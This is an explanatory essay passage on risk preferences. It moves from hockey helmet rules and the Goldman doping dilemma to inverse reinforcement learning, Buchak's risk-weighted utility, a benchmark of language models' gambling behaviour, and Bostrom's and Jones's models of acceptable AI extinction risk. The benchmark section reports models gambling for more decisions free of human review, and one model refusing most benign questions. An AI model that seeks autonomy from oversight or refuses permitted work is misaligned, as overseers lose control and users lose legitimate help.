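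The unnamed player's explanation doesn't quite fit a prisoner's dilemma either. With the table's payoffs, he should go bare-headed whatever the others do, but he said he went bare-headed because they did. Suppose instead that a bare head gives an advantage of only 1, and that a player who wears a helmet against a bare-headed opponent loses 2 to ridicule. Two helmeted players still get 2 each, and two bare-headed players get 0. A helmeted player facing a bare-headed one still gets −1, but the bare-headed one now gets 1 instead of 3. Each player then does best by copying his opponent.

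Schelling also discusses cases like this, in which a group can settle at either of two stable outcomes and get stuck at the worse one because nobody wants to switch first. A rule is then needed only to get everyone to switch. If the league later dropped the rule, players would keep wearing helmets, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would take them off.

Vanity complicates both versions. Schelling points out that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may seem cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. A vain player could therefore want a rule even if every opponent already wore a helmet by choice. Similarly, a climber learns less about her courage from an ordinary route when a harder one is open.

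### After the 1979 rule

The National Hockey League made helmets mandatory in August 1979, eleven years after Bill Masterton died of a head injury from a game. The rule covered anyone who signed a first professional contract after 1 June that year, while players who had signed earlier could go without a helmet if they signed a waiver. Most players already wore helmets before the rule. Hockey Blog in Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020) quotes a statement by the league and the players' union that 70 per cent wore them in the 1978–79 season.

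For that 70 per cent, playing bare-headed can't have been the best choice. Perhaps younger players had grown used to helmets and lost little by wearing one. If the advantage of a bare head in the table falls below 2, a helmet becomes the best choice whatever the opponent does. But helmets remained a handicap for some players. Harold Snepsts, one of the last to play without one, told The Hockey News that he had tried a couple but couldn't hear well in them. According to the NHL, Craig MacTavish was the last player without a helmet, and Sportskeeda's *Who was the last NHL player to not wear a helmet* reports that he went without one until the 1996–97 season.

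The league then ran something close to an experiment by making helmets optional for everyone from the 1992–93 season, probably in the hope that fans would find it easier to recognise the stars. If hockey had still been a prisoner's dilemma, players across the league should have taken their helmets off. The Hockey News reports that five veterans were already playing without helmets, and that only one other player, Greg Smyth of the Calgary Flames, took his off. Accounts differ on whether he went without it for four games or eleven. The league restored the rule after two seasons.

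This is good evidence that playing without a helmet was not the best choice for most players by 1992. It doesn't show whether they were copying one another or had stopped finding helmets a handicap, and it can't show what the players of 1969 wanted.

Some players still take their helmets off in warm-ups, where doing so gives them no advantage over an opponent, so they must have some other reason. Fox Sports' *NHL sends memo about wearing helmets in pregame warmups* reports that Ottawa and New Jersey broke the league's rule on warm-up helmets within a few days of each other. Ottawa was trying to end a losing streak, and New Jersey was celebrating a teammate's thousandth game.

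Since 1979 the league has brought in other equipment in much the same way, by exempting players who were already there.

| Season | Equipment required | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | Helmet | Players who signed professionally by 1 June 1979 and sign a waiver |
| 2013–14 | Visor | Players with at least 25 NHL games |
| 2026–27 | Neck protection | Players with at least one NHL game |

Many veterans started wearing visors although they didn't have to. Sports Illustrated's *The NHL's Latest Rule Change and How It Will Affect Nashville Players* names only four players in the league who still play without one: Ryan O'Reilly, Ryan Reaves, Jamie Benn and Zach Bogosian.

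Snepsts thinks helmets and visors made hockey less safe, because players began to carry their sticks higher once opponents wore visors. That would be an unusual kind of risk compensation, in which one player takes less care and another gets hurt. Each player might then be right to wear a visor even though all would be safer if nobody did, which is the reverse of the pattern in the helmet table. However, this is one man's memory, and players may have raised their sticks for other reasons.

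Even with a helmet rule, players can compete by wearing as little helmet as it allows. In 1996, after years of negotiation with the union, the league required certified helmets with at least five-eighths of an inch of padding. But according to The Washington Times (2000), it let older players such as Wayne Gretzky keep the lighter ones they preferred. The new neck rule is worded to address this problem. The Hockey News' *Which Sharks Prospects Aren't Affected by the New Neckguard Regulations?* (2026) quotes a ban on rolling, taping or cutting the material, which must also meet a set standard of cut resistance.

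### Players who refuse both the gear and the rule

The neck rule followed the death of Adam Johnson, a former NHL player whose neck was cut by a skate during a game in England in 2023. The American Hockey League, the main league below the NHL, has required all skaters to wear neck protection since the 2024–25 season (ABC News, *American Hockey League mandates neck protection this season*). The PWHL, the women's professional league, has announced that all its players must wear it from 2026–27 (PWHL, 2026). In the NHL, neck protection remains optional for anyone who has already played there.

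Most NHL players seem to want neck guards to be optional. Tri-City News' *NHL's amended CBA means more players will look like Conor Garland* reports that only 55 of the league's 708 skaters wore one in 2024–25, and that 78 per cent of players polled by The Athletic opposed making them compulsory. The player quoted in Newsweek went without protective gear but wanted a rule requiring it, whereas most of these players wanted neither the gear nor the rule.

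The players' opposition to a rule suggests that a prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain what they wear, since most would then have favoured one. They may find neck guards uncomfortable, think the danger too small to matter, or object to being forced to wear them. Garland, a Vancouver forward, has worn a neck guard since 2023 and says he doesn't feel it, but he still thinks each player should decide for himself. The poll does not show whether players know how likely a serious cut is, so some may be underestimating the risk, as some BASE jumpers seem to underestimate the danger of a jump.

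The union did agree to a rule, but it exempts current members. Suppose neck guards had the payoffs in the helmet table and a fifth of a veteran's opponents wore them. His average payoff would be 0.6 if he went without one, compared with 2 under a rule for everyone. Players in that position should have asked for a rule that covered everyone. They accepted one for newcomers only, which suggests they did not much want to wear neck guards themselves.

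A player's equipment can be a misleading guide to his preferences. According to Sports Illustrated, Brady Martin, a young Nashville player, wore neck protection in the American Hockey League, where it was mandatory, but went without it in most of his games for Nashville, where it was optional. Someone who saw him only in the lower league might conclude that he liked it. Even his choice in Nashville is ambiguous, since he may have disliked how it felt or wanted to look like his teammates.

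### Would athletes die to win?

A hockey player can make a dangerous choice without liking danger or being willing to sacrifice everything to win. According to a well-known claim, though, many athletes would sacrifice almost anything to win. Between 1982 and 1995, the American physician Robert Goldman repeatedly asked world-class athletes whether they would take a drug that guaranteed a gold medal but would kill them in five years. He reported that about half said yes.

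Because the drug guarantees the medal, athletes don't have to consider what their rivals are taking, although the guarantee could not hold for two athletes in the same race. Their answers should therefore reflect their tastes rather than the pressure of competition. A 21-year-old athlete who expects to live another 60 years would give up 55 of them by taking the drug. If the rest of life is worth 100 and all years are equally good, the medal would have to be worth about 92 to justify taking it.

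Connor, Woolf and Mazanov put the question to 212 athletes at a track and field meeting in Canada and reported the results in *Would they dope?* (2013). Each athlete considered three versions of the drug. All three guaranteed an Olympic gold medal, and the illegal ones were undetectable.

| Drug | Death in five years? | Accepted, out of 212 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Yes | 2 (0.9%) |
| Legal | Yes | 13 (6.1%) |
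| Illegal | Not mentioned | 25 (11.8%) |

The three versions let us check whether the athletes' answers are consistent. Let $G$ be the value of the medal to an athlete, $C$ the cost of cheating and $D$ the cost of dying in five years. Connor and colleagues note that nobody who accepted the legal, fatal drug also accepted the illegal one with no mention of death. The 13 athletes who took the legal drug therefore valued the medal above $D$ but below $C$, so they thought cheating was worse than dying. The 25 who took the illegal drug thought dying was worse. Both patterns are consistent, though a person might mind cheating less if the death were real.

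The two athletes who accepted Goldman's original bargain are harder to make sense of. Their answer implies that

$$G > C + D$$

If cheating and dying both reduce utility, $G$ must outweigh each loss separately, so these athletes should have accepted the other two drugs as well, but nobody accepted both. Unless the two athletes saw some attraction in cheating or in an early death, at least one of their answers was probably careless or a joke. The replication therefore provides little evidence that even 1 per cent of the athletes would really take the bargain.

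### Why the two results differ

Goldman asked his question aloud and always mentioned the medal before the death, which might have encouraged people to say yes. To test this, Connor and colleagues randomly assigned athletes to an interviewer or a laptop in a screened-off area, and varied the order of the medal and the death. Neither made a significant difference. Because so few people accepted, the researchers could have missed a small effect, but a small effect would not explain the fall in acceptance from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

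The athletes also differed. Goldman's were world-class, and Connor and colleagues suggest that he may have approached mainly people in power sports. Their own sample averaged just under 21 years old, and they counted anyone who had competed at state or provincial level as elite. However, 43 of them (20.3 per cent) had competed internationally. If half of those 43 had accepted, that group alone would have produced about 21 acceptances.

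Attitudes to drugs may also have changed. Goldman asked his question during and just after the Cold War, when sport had weaker rules on doping and enforced them unevenly. Athletes now hear constantly that doping is wrong, so fewer may be willing to do it, or to admit that they would. Goldman's figure may also have been wrong from the start. He wrote little about how he recruited people, and Connor and colleagues know of no peer review of his surveys.

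Nobody can repeat the survey with the athletes of 1982, but there is no good evidence today that half of elite athletes would die for a medal. Athletes don't even seem more willing than other people to accept such a bargain. In *Would you dope?*, Connor and Mazanov (2009) put it to 250 members of the Australian public by telephone, and two accepted.

An athlete who refuses the bargain may still be willing to take large risks. Someone who values a gold medal at 50, half of everything she has to live for, would refuse a drug that would take 92 from her. But by the inequality $B > pL$, she would accept any chance of immediate death below 50 per cent for the same medal, and hardly any sport is that dangerous. The replication gives us reason to doubt that many athletes have an almost unlimited $B$, but every athlete who refused could still have a $B$ large enough to justify any ordinary risk in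 sport.

The refusals may not measure how much athletes want to win. Woolf, Mazanov and Connor (2017), in *The Goldman Dilemma is dead*, looked into why so few had accepted. According to a summary by Adelphi University, the athletes they interviewed did not believe that a pill could replace training, nutrition and skill, and felt that taking it would undermine years of work by themselves, their coaches and their parents. For these athletes, a medal from a pill is a different outcome from a medal they have earned, much as Ebert and Robertson think that a climb without danger is a different climb. An athlete who turns down the pill might therefore still risk her life on a difficult vault.

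Goldman's question also leaves out the competition athletes face when deciding whether to dope. A real drug doesn't guarantee a win, and its advantage shrinks if rivals take it too, just as the advantage of playing without a helmet shrinks when opponents also go without. Researchers could ask athletes whether they would take a risky drug if none of their rivals did, whether they would if all of them did, and whether they would vote for a test that caught everyone. An athlete who would dope in both cases but vote for the test faces the same prisoner's dilemma as Schelling's hockey players, and we can infer very little from her doping about how much danger she wants in her sport.

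## What a machine could learn from watching a climber

Some AI researchers rely on revealed preference, much as economists do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behaviour and works out a reward function that would explain it. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and the person's total utility is the sum of those numbers over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and the program learns which actions produce a high total.

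*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives reasons for wanting a program to learn a person's reward function rather than copy what he does. A program that copies a climber's moves on one cliff is useless on another, and it can't do better than he does. If a program instead learned how much he values a summit and how much he minds danger, it could suggest routes on mountains he has never visited.

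Most of these programs assume that the person approximately maximises utility. The usual version is called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe its appeal and its limits. The chance that someone picks an option $c$ is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility times a number $\beta$:

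$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta\,EU(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\,EU(c')}}$$

Under this formula, people choose better options more often, and they make large mistakes less often than small ones. If $\beta$ is 0, they choose at random. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer they come to always choosing the best option. Developers also use this formula to train chatbots on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

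For a climber who can either climb or stay at home, let staying at home have a utility of 0. The climb then has an expected utility of $B - pL$, the two sides of the inequality from the start, and

$$P(\text{climb}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(B-pL)}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, he climbs 88 per cent of the time if the climb is better than staying home by 2, and half the time if the two are equally good.

### One climb, several sets of values

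Suppose a climber accepts a 1 per cent chance of death, and the rest of his life is worth 100 to him. If he judges the danger correctly and maximises expected utility, the climb is worth at least 1 to him. If he believes the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the climb is worth at least 0.1. If he knows the true figure but gives it too much weight, the climb would have to be worth more. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting for losses, 1 per cent counts as about 4 per cent, so the minimum would be about 4.

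A machine designed to help him has to determine which of these is true. If the climb is worth 3 to him, it should help him plan the route. If the climb is worth 0.3 and he has the odds wrong, going leaves him 0.7 worse off on balance, and the machine should tell him how dangerous the route is.

Watching him for longer may not help. Suppose the program records many of his decisions about routes of different danger and fits the formula to how often he goes. The second column of the table assumes he knows the odds, the climb is worth 3 and $\beta$ is 1. The third assumes he thinks every route is ten times safer than it is, the climb is worth 0.3 and $\beta$ is 10. Both columns give $\beta(B-pL)$, using his believed chance of death for $p$.

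| True chance of death | Knows the odds, $B = 3$ | Underestimates them, $B = 0.3$ | How often he climbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 3% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | −2 | −2 | 12% |

The two explanations predict the same behaviour on every route. If a program is built on the assumption that the climber knows the odds, its estimate of how much he values climbing will be ten times the true figure. A thousand more Saturdays of data will only narrow the margin of error around that wrong estimate.

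### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem is much more general. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what he wants, and a planner, which turns that into behaviour. The planner includes all his skill, false beliefs and biases. They suppose that the machine already knows what he would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, every reward function fits, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into the behaviour he shows.

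Scientists often choose between explanations of the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of the explanation. By this measure, some absurd explanations of the climber do very well:

- He wants nothing, and his planner would produce the same behaviour whatever he wanted.
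- He wants to make exactly the movements he makes, each for its own sake.
- He wants to avoid exactly those movements, and always does what he likes least.

Any explanation has to generate the climber's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. These three explanations add almost nothing to the description, so they are close to the minimum length. Every sensible explanation also has an absurd counterpart. Suppose the sensible one is that he loves summits, fears falling and plans fairly well. The absurd one is that he hates summits, longs to fall, and plans fairly well to get the opposite of what he wants. A machine that believed this would try to help him fall. The two explanations are about equally simple, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one on his desires and one on his planning.

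Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the three in the list. It has to include the strength of each of the climber's biases, and people disagree about what counts as a bias, as they do about Allais's lotteries. The result also depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann think no reasonable language would work like that.

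Nobody who meets the climber thinks he wants to fall. People often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

### What to add to behaviour

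A machine can still learn what the climber wants if its designers give it some of these assumptions. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues gave a program a list of possible biases, such as short-sighted planning, and had it infer a person's preferences and biases together. This works only for biases on the list. If the list includes impatience but not overconfidence, the program will attribute an overconfident climber's risk-taking to a strong desire to climb.

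Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a more general assumption, resource rationality, that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A program built on this assumption gives more weight to choices people have thought about longer. A route the climber chose over a winter of planning would count for more than his decision to keep going at 2 pm. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to put into practice.

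Resource rationality seems to rule out the climber who longs to fall, because a lack of time or attention wouldn't make someone do the opposite of what he wants at every step. It is less useful for distinguishing between the table's two columns. Someone who concludes from hundreds of safe days that climbing is safe may be making sensible use of limited evidence, and so may someone who knows the danger and climbs because he loves it.

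The easiest way to separate those two is to ask him how many people die on the route. His answer is also behaviour, so the machine has to assume that he is being honest, but that is a much smaller assumption than supposing that he knows the odds. It would have to ask him other things too, because a man who goes back to the mountains every year may enjoy them or only remember them fondly, and an athlete who takes a risk because rivals do may wish that none of them took it.

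### What preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues believe that even a complete and accurate record of the climber's preferences would be a poor guide to his values. They oppose what they call the preferentist approach, which holds that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the people it serves.

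One objection Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise is that a preference ranks two options without giving the reason. Suppose the climber prefers a long ridge to the tourist path up the same mountain, and somebody builds a cable car to the ridge. If he liked the ridge for its solitude, he will now avoid it, and if he liked it for its difficulty, he won't care. A machine that has learned only his ranking can't tell which reason he had. The researchers want machines to learn the concepts behind these rankings, such as beauty or health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it.

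They also object that a utility function makes everything comparable. Suppose the climber can't say whether a month in the Himalaya or a month with his newborn daughter would be better. If he thought them equally good, a slightly better weather forecast would make him prefer the mountains. If he still can't say after the forecast improves, no pair of numbers describes his view, because one number must be higher or the two must be equal. A machine that assigns numbers to his options anyway might steer him towards a choice he never judged to be better.

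The usual defence of the completeness axiom is that people who break it can lose out through a series of trades. The climber could trade a good-weather permit for the month at home, since he does not prefer either, and then trade the month at home for a permit with worse weather, leaving him worse off than when he started. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that the climber can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one he has already given up. If that is right, incomplete preferences need not leave him worse off.

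Promises cause a different difficulty. In the simplest kind of inverse reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the present situation and action. Climbing on at 2.05 pm is the same movement whether or not the climber promised to turn back at 2 pm, so the program can't account for the broken promise unless its designers include promises in the description of the situation. A utility function over whole expeditions can include the promise. But it can also give a utility of 1 to what the climber did and 0 to everything else, which would explain any expedition, just as an unlimited $B$ explains any jump.

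Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems with broad tasks follow standards for their role, negotiated by the people affected, instead of the user's preferences. A mountain guide works somewhat like this. The client picks the peak, but a good guide mentions the avalanche forecast even if the client would rather not hear it.

Utility functions are still useful, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim otherwise. A utility function is compact, whereas a list of every comparison the climber might make would be enormous and give little guidance about a new choice. They also think people are usually willing to trade their values against each other within a narrow task. If the climber is choosing between three routes for Saturday, a function that combines danger, length and rock quality could rank them quite well, but it would be a bad guide to whether he should have children.

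Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that nobody could ever write down a complete utility function, because too many variables interact for any computer to evaluate them all. He accepts that such calculations are possible when there are few options and criteria, but doubts that they often beat an experienced person. So the objections count most against using one function for someone's whole life. For Saturday's routes, a mistake about what the climber believes is likely to matter more.

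### Buchak's rational caution

A machine that acts for the climber also has to decide how cautious to be on his behalf. Under expected utility theory, he can be cautious about money or years of life, but not about utility itself. The theory treats two gambles with the same expected utility as equally good, however widely the outcomes of each may vary.

The philosopher Lara Buchak disagrees, and in 2013 she set out a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, let $w$ be the utility of the worse one, $b$ the utility of the better one and $q$ the chance of the better one. Then

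$$REU = w + r(q)(b-w)$$

The person is sure of at least $w$ and has a chance $q$ of gaining a further $b-w$. The function $r$ determines how much that chance counts. If $r(q) = q$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(q) = q^2$, the person is cautious, because a chance of improvement counts for less than its probability.

Suppose that death has a utility of 0, staying at home 100, and a climb he survives 102, and that he has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. His expected utility from climbing is $0.99 \times 102 = 100.98$, so a maximiser climbs. With $r(q) = q^2$ the climb is worth only

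$$0 + 0.99^2 \times 102 = 99.97$$

so he stays at home. With this $r$, any small chance of death counts about double.

The theory also allows the popular choices between Allais's lotteries. With more than two outcomes, it multiplies each further gain in utility by $r(q)$, where $q$ is the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With $r(q) = q^2$, A is worth 1 and B 0.990, while D is worth 0.020 and C 0.012. Preferring A to B and D to C breaks the independence axiom, but Buchak thinks a rational person may do so.

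Her formula resembles the probability weighting of prospect theory, but she does not regard the weights as a mistake. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) quotes her explanation that two people can want the same things equally strongly and agree about the odds, yet one may care more about guaranteeing a fairly good outcome and the other about keeping the chance of a very good one. These are different strategies for getting what they want, and neither the utilities nor the probabilities determine which to adopt. The long-run argument for considering only the average does not settle it either, because the climber will get only one of the outcomes.

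A defender of expected utility can reply that the two people do not really value the outcomes equally. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of Pat, who gets to the airport three hours before her flight, and Matt, who gets there one hour before. Supposedly, each dislikes waiting and missing flights as much as the other does. But Pat may also feel anxious when she leaves little time. Her utilities should then include that anxiety, and they can explain her early arrival without a special attitude to risk.

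A machine that only watches the climber also can't distinguish his caution from how little he values the climb. If he turns down the 1 per cent risk, he may value the climb at 2 and have the kind of caution Buchak describes, or he may value it at 0.9 and be an ordinary utility maximiser.

### Whose attitude should the agent have?

Clatterbuck and colleagues write about AI agents, systems that take complex actions with little supervision. They imagine Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one and have an even chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate would take that chance, while Kate would book the dull one. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both, and one of them would be unhappy with it.

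They describe two ways to design such an agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk as closely as it can. With an off-the-shelf tool, developers choose the attitude to risk, and users pick from a range of tools after seeing how each has performed, much as investors pick from a few standard portfolios. Developers can also combine the two, for example with an agent that copies its user except where the user is unreasonable. A self-driving car should not copy a driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the limit, since other people would share the danger.

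Which design is better depends partly on whether people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if he only wanted money, but if he also minded the gamble itself, he has lost something even though he is richer. Climbers who value a climb partly for its danger also care about risk itself, so a proxy suits them better. A tool that quietly moved them to safer routes would remove part of what they value.

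Copying a person's attitude to risk is difficult when he has more than one. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a client who makes the safe choice for every investment will very probably have much less to retire on, which he may dislike even more than the risk. People's attitudes to risk in different parts of life are also only weakly related, so watching a man climb would give a program little guidance on how to invest his pension. Buchak argues that anyone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should take the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. An agent that followed this rule would seldom suggest a climb to such a user.

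### How AI models gamble

To build either kind of agent, developers need a way to set a model's attitude to risk. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried this with six small language models. On a 13-question personal finance test, one model scored 22.7 without instructions about risk, 44.6 when told to be aggressive and 15.9 when told to be cautious. Instructions could push a model in the right direction, but not precisely enough to produce a particular attitude. Further training on sample choices worked better.

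Wang and colleagues also tried to infer the models' utility functions from their choices between lotteries. The best function they found predicted 94 per cent of one model's choices but only 60 per cent of another's, when guessing would get about half right. The second fit is too poor to justify calling that model cautious or bold.

In November 2026, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues published a larger set of tests in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They had models choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and varied the sure number to find where each model switched. A model that goes by the average payoff takes the gamble over 9 sure tokens but not over 10, so its switching point is about 9.5. A lower switching point means more caution. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for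 GPT-5.6.

In another test, the researchers asked nine models to choose for themselves, for a human or for another AI, and to estimate what the human or the other AI would want. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
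| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Most people are cautious in such gambles, so the models that became more cautious when choosing for a human probably came closer to what the human would want. GPT-5.6 Sol was equally cautious whether or not it was choosing for a human.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that many newer models simply calculate the average and act on it. Older models could usually do the sum too, but they more often let the story around the numbers change their choice. In one story, an AI could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the certain 14, explaining that independence was not something it should try to maximise. When the certain option was 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol still took the gamble because its average was 45. (The explanations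 a model writes may not be the real causes of its choice.)

An agent that chose by the average number of dollars would not be maximising expected utility, and it would tell Bernoulli's poor man to pay his 9,000 ducats. Newer models do not always choose this way. GPT-5.6 Sol went by the average when a gamble was worth 10 dollars on average, but when it was worth 10 million, the model would give up about 8 per cent of the average to be certain. For Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, that share rose from about 5 per cent to 15. Someone who tested an agent with a small sum could therefore be surprised by what it did with a large one.

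Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main comparison. It refused the question about independent decisions 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first, but only 1 per cent when the certain option came first. It seems to have been reacting to the wording.

All the gambles had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that models, like people, may treat very small chances of extreme outcomes differently. They also do not know whether a model's answers about imaginary lotteries predict what it does when it acts on its own. A climber who wanted an AI agent to choose his routes could learn from these results how it bets tokens for him, but not how it would treat a 1 per cent chance of killing him.

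## Calculating how much AI risk to accept

A climber who accepts a 1 per cent chance of death is deciding mainly for himself, but a company that launches a powerful enough AI system might be imposing that risk, or a far larger one, on everybody. A few economists and philosophers have used expected utility theory to calculate how large a risk would be worth taking.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, but here he counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He thinks launching a superintelligence is more like a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the usual comparison. The operation may kill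 her, but without it she will die before long anyway. Likewise, about 170,000 people already die every day.

### Forty years or 1,400

In the simplest version of the model, the only choice is between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance $x$ of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

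$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true whenever $x$ is below about 97 per cent. In the inequality $B > pL$, the benefit $B$ is 1,360 extra years and the loss $L$ is 1,400, because a person who dies in a failed launch also misses the long life.

The result depends on the length of that life. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

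### What waiting adds

Developers could also launch later, when safety research has reduced the danger. Bostrom assumes that the chance of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls by a fixed fraction each year, so that after $t$ years it is $p_0e^{-rt}$. Life expectancy with a launch at time $t$ is

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1 in 40, and $m_1$ is the rate after a successful one, 1 in 1,400. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if developers launch as soon as the risk falls to

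$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

People have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during each year they wait for the launch. Waiting is worthwhile only while the danger of the launch is falling fast enough to make up for that. The table applies the formula to a launch that would initially have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
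| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The case for a long wait before launching advanced AI is strongest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research achieves little, people die during the wait while AI gets little safer, and if it achieves a lot, the work is soon done.

Discounting, which means giving later years less weight, favours a longer wait. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years, because people are impatient for the better life.

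Discounting makes much more difference to the choice between now and never. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, 1,400 expected years of life have a present value of about 33 years, and 40 have one of about 18. If life is no better after the launch, the cut-off falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure holds only if people value a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year.

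Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study that system, and much more slowly later. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

### Diminishing value of life-years

So far every year has counted equally. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. We can allow for this by supposing that the utility of $T$ years is $T^{\alpha}$, the same kind of function that Riddel and Kolstoe fitted to racers and climbers. If $\alpha$ is 1, every year adds the same amount, and the smaller it is, the less the later years add. If we treat 40 and 1,400 years as fixed lifespans, the cut-off is

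$$x < 1-\left(\frac{40}{1400}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The middle column of the table shows what the same person would want from a simpler gamble, in which she gives up 40 certain years of life for a chance of 80 and dies immediately if she loses.

| $\alpha$ | Chance of 80 years she would need | Highest acceptable risk of a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 55% | 95% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 93% |
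| 0.65 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 30% |

Bostrom takes $\alpha$ from health economics, where estimates typically lie between 0.65 and 0.85, and uses 0.74 in his main calculations. At those values, the cut-off stays above 90 per cent. In the timing model, using 0.74 lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. For the cut-off to fall to 30 per cent, a person would have to refuse a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of doubling her remaining life and a 10 per cent chance of killing her today. That is more caution than the health economists found, but it does not seem unreasonable for someone with young children.

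### Jones's calculation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, models how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He published the model in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), but the figures below come from the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones takes the value of a statistical life to be about 10 million dollars for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. That makes a year of life worth about 250,000 dollars, or six times what the average American consumes in a year. For each remaining year of life, another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss worth about 6 per cent of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10 per cent. The model implies that society should keep using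 AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the loss equals the gain.

How long society should use the AI depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones measures with a coefficient $\gamma$. The higher $\gamma$ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent and $\gamma$ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the total risk is one in three. If $\gamma$ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should never start, for either value of $\gamma$. Jones says he made up these yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

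In his second model, there is a single risk at launch. AI can also halve the death rate, so people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

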